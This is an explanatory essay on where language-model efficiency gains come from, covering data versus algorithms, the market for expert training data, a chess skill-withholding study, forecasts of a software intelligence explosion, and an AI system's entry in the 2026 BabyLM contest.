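GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At a tenfold improvement each year, DeepSeek-V3 should use computing power about a million times more effectively than GPT-2, but the two models' designs are not very different. Ho thinks better data accounts for most of the improvement that the designs don't explain. He credits the best version of this argument to the researcher Beren Millidge, who made it in August 2025. Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages. They now process the text heavily, generate much of it with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they want the model to do. Millidge also pointed to the large sums they spend on data.

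Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy's nanochat reached the same score on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, suggests a possible breakdown of this 600-fold saving.

| Source of the saving | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
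| Software better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 |

These are guesses that multiply to the right total, but the training data did change a lot. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat on selected educational pages.

Some apparent savings come from not counting another model's training. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 3 percent of its training computation. That 3 percent excludes the computation used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed to learn from.

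Algorithms have improved too. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that hold the text fixed, such as GPT-BERT and the ensembles that get several times more out of 100 million tokens. Ho adds that some studies tried to exclude imitation and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. But the February essay estimates that all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla ratio, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year. That estimate seems closer to the experimental evidence than a tenfold gain every year.

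The two explanations have different consequences for developers. A better algorithm lets every developer train a better program on the data they already have. Better data lets them train on fewer tokens, but someone first has to find, filter or write that data.

### The market for expert data

A large new industry produces some of this data. The workers who labelled ImageNet only needed to be able to recognise things like a Burmese cat. Scale AI and similar companies have since moved from crowdsourced labels to work by qualified specialists, according to Forethought. OpenAI's "Project Mercury" reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Other job listings are for lawyers to write realistic merger reviews and consultants to produce template market research.

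Developers also buy practice environments, simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and an automatic check scores the result. For example, the start-up Mechanize builds them from real software that the model has to reproduce.

Surge AI, one of the main suppliers, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025, according to the review for Epoch AI. The review also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments. Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2026 that the industry earned billions of dollars a year and would soon earn tens of billions.

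Patel also explains that developers accept such inefficient training because a model needs to learn a skill only once and can then use it in billions of conversations. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never be worth training.

### Does each new skill need its own data?

Patel takes this market as evidence that models still learn one skill at a time, each from its own large set of examples. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) studied a related question by withholding the training signal for particular skills.

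In chess, a player whose king is under attack is in check and must end the attack on the next move. Marosi and Antal trained models on chess games that included replies to check, but did not train them to predict those replies. A model with 64 million parameters still learned much of how to reply to check from the rest of the games. It ranked the move played first among the legal replies 64 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a normally trained model and 30 percent for guessing. But it gave about half of its probability to moves that left the king in check, compared with 2 percent for the normal model.

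The researchers then restored the missing training signal. The most advanced models needed less than 1 percent of the tokens that a new model needs to reach the same level, or 3 to 7.5 percent counting the steps needed to restart training. They needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn an arbitrary rule, just as hard to learn from scratch, as to learn the real one, so they had learned something specific about escaping check.

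The saving also grew as the models improved. For chess, the share of the original tokens needed was roughly

$$0.30 \times 10^{-1.12x}$$

where *x* is how far a normally trained model at the same stage exceeds the target, measured in log-odds. Suppose the target is to give legal replies 60 percent of the probability. If the normal model gives them 80 percent, the withheld skill takes about 2.4 percent of the original tokens. If it gives them 90 percent, the skill takes about 0.3 percent. The team found the same pattern when it filtered most of the programming language Rust out of the text for a model with 7 billion parameters.

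One result supports Patel. The researchers took a smaller model that had never seen a check and trained it on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which no piece can block. The probability the model gave to legal replies to knight checks rose from 57 to 90 percent. Where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability it gave to blocking fell from 39 to 35 percent, as it also did after training on ordinary moves. Training on examples of blocking raised that probability to 89 percent.

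A skill may need its own examples, as Patel says, but a better model needs fewer of them. The skills tested were narrow, though, and in fields the models already knew well. A model that has read a lot of law but never seen anyone conduct a merger review has more to learn.

### Fields that are short of data and fields that are short of computing power

Progress on mathematics problems, coding tasks and board games depends largely on computing power, because a program can check each attempt.

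For languages with little available text, such as Basque or Punjabi, training repeatedly on the same text helps, but extra computing power cannot supply words that nobody wrote down. In medicine, many records exist, but hospitals keep them private, and a rare disease may have few patients to learn from.

Materials science falls between these cases. More computing power produces more simulated data, although each example takes a lot of computation. But simulated data can't replace laboratory measurements where the simulations are inaccurate.

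In office work, the missing data is mostly a record of how people do their jobs. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in one occupation could record about 300 years of experience in four months by wearing cameras and recording their screens. Getting permission to use the data may be harder than collecting it, because private data is many companies' main advantage over competitors, and AI companies now win customers by promising never to train on it. Forethought expects companies to agree to deals in which a model trained on a company's data works only for that company. These deals would protect the company's advantage, but models would learn more slowly than if many companies pooled their data.

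### Could automated research produce a better learner?

According to Patel, the leading developers plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve the data problem. Forethought's September 2026 essay argues that this could work. It describes a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without more chips or human researchers, and considers four ways data might prevent it or limit its effects.

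Forethought argues that automated researchers would address the need for millions of recordings of every job by looking for a new learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. It says an algorithm developed on computer tasks could work in a factory, because learning algorithms transfer much better than the networks they train. For example, AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers could also test a new algorithm on very different digital tasks before trying it on physical ones.

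Another objection is that AI progress has depended on rapidly growing datasets. Forethought replies that software progress, by definition, means getting the same result from fewer resources, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Forethought thinks the other two bottlenecks would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. Developers now improve their data largely by using human experts, which won't work once models are better than the experts. Models would then have to produce better examples themselves, by thinking longer or by attempting tasks whose results a program can check. Models also learned current techniques from millions of explanations and programs, which new techniques lack. Forethought calls the resources needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax".

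A slowdown need not stop the acceleration. Suppose three successive advances would take 8, 4 and 2 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 12, 6 and 3 months, so each still takes half as long as the one before. This depends on the slowdown staying about the same. If good data became twice as hard to produce at every step, all the steps would take equally long. Forethought argues that the slowdown would stay roughly constant, and would be surprised if data bottlenecks more than doubled the total time.

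The reply about software progress is the weakest of the four. Much of the measured progress seems to come from larger training runs and from better data, often made with human help. Forethought concedes that progress might be half as fast if computing power for training stopped growing, and that this could plausibly prevent the explosion, but it classes this as a shortage of computing power. It also says it is unclear how much the data efficiency of language model training has improved. So the strongest reason to expect a much better learner is that people prove one is possible.

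Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives an outside estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion, from the research organisation GovAI. In his model, an explosion requires each doubling of total research to more than double both AI's efficiency, meaning how much research it can do per unit of computing power, and the amount of research that would be possible if the tasks AI can't do were the only limit. His central estimates were 1.07 doublings for the first, which is barely enough, and 3.45 for the second. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of his simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The model has no term for data and leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments. Including such limits would probably lower the 49 percent.

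### An AI system enters BabyLM

An AI system has already done research on data efficiency. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how Qiushi Engine, a research system from Zhejiang University, entered the 10-million-word track of the 2026 BabyLM contest. The human team set the goals, provided two processors and specified what each stage had to deliver. The system reviewed the literature, designed and ran the experiments, and analysed the results.

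The system first paired passages with shorter restatements of the same content, and used the words saved to add 20 percent more pairs. A model trained this way was 0.8 points behind the comparison model after reading 20 million words, counting repeats, but 1.3 points ahead after 70 million. With other changes to the network and its training added, the system's model scored 42.02 on the contest's average of nine measures.

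The system then investigated why restatements helped. When predicting a passage, models trained on exact repetitions made less use of a related earlier passage, while those trained on restatements made more. The effect mostly disappeared when the two passages were too far apart to fit in the model's input together. The system applied this finding by hiding more of the nearby words during training, so that the model had to use words further back. It scored the model on only some of the hidden words, and also trained it to keep its earlier predictions on ordinary text.

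The new model scored 42.25, the highest on the public leaderboard on September 8, 2026. The best entry from outside the team scored 41.80. Ordinary further training brought the first model to 42.09 and 42.12 in two runs, so the new method added only about 0.1 to 0.2 points. The paper doesn't estimate how much text the improvement would save.
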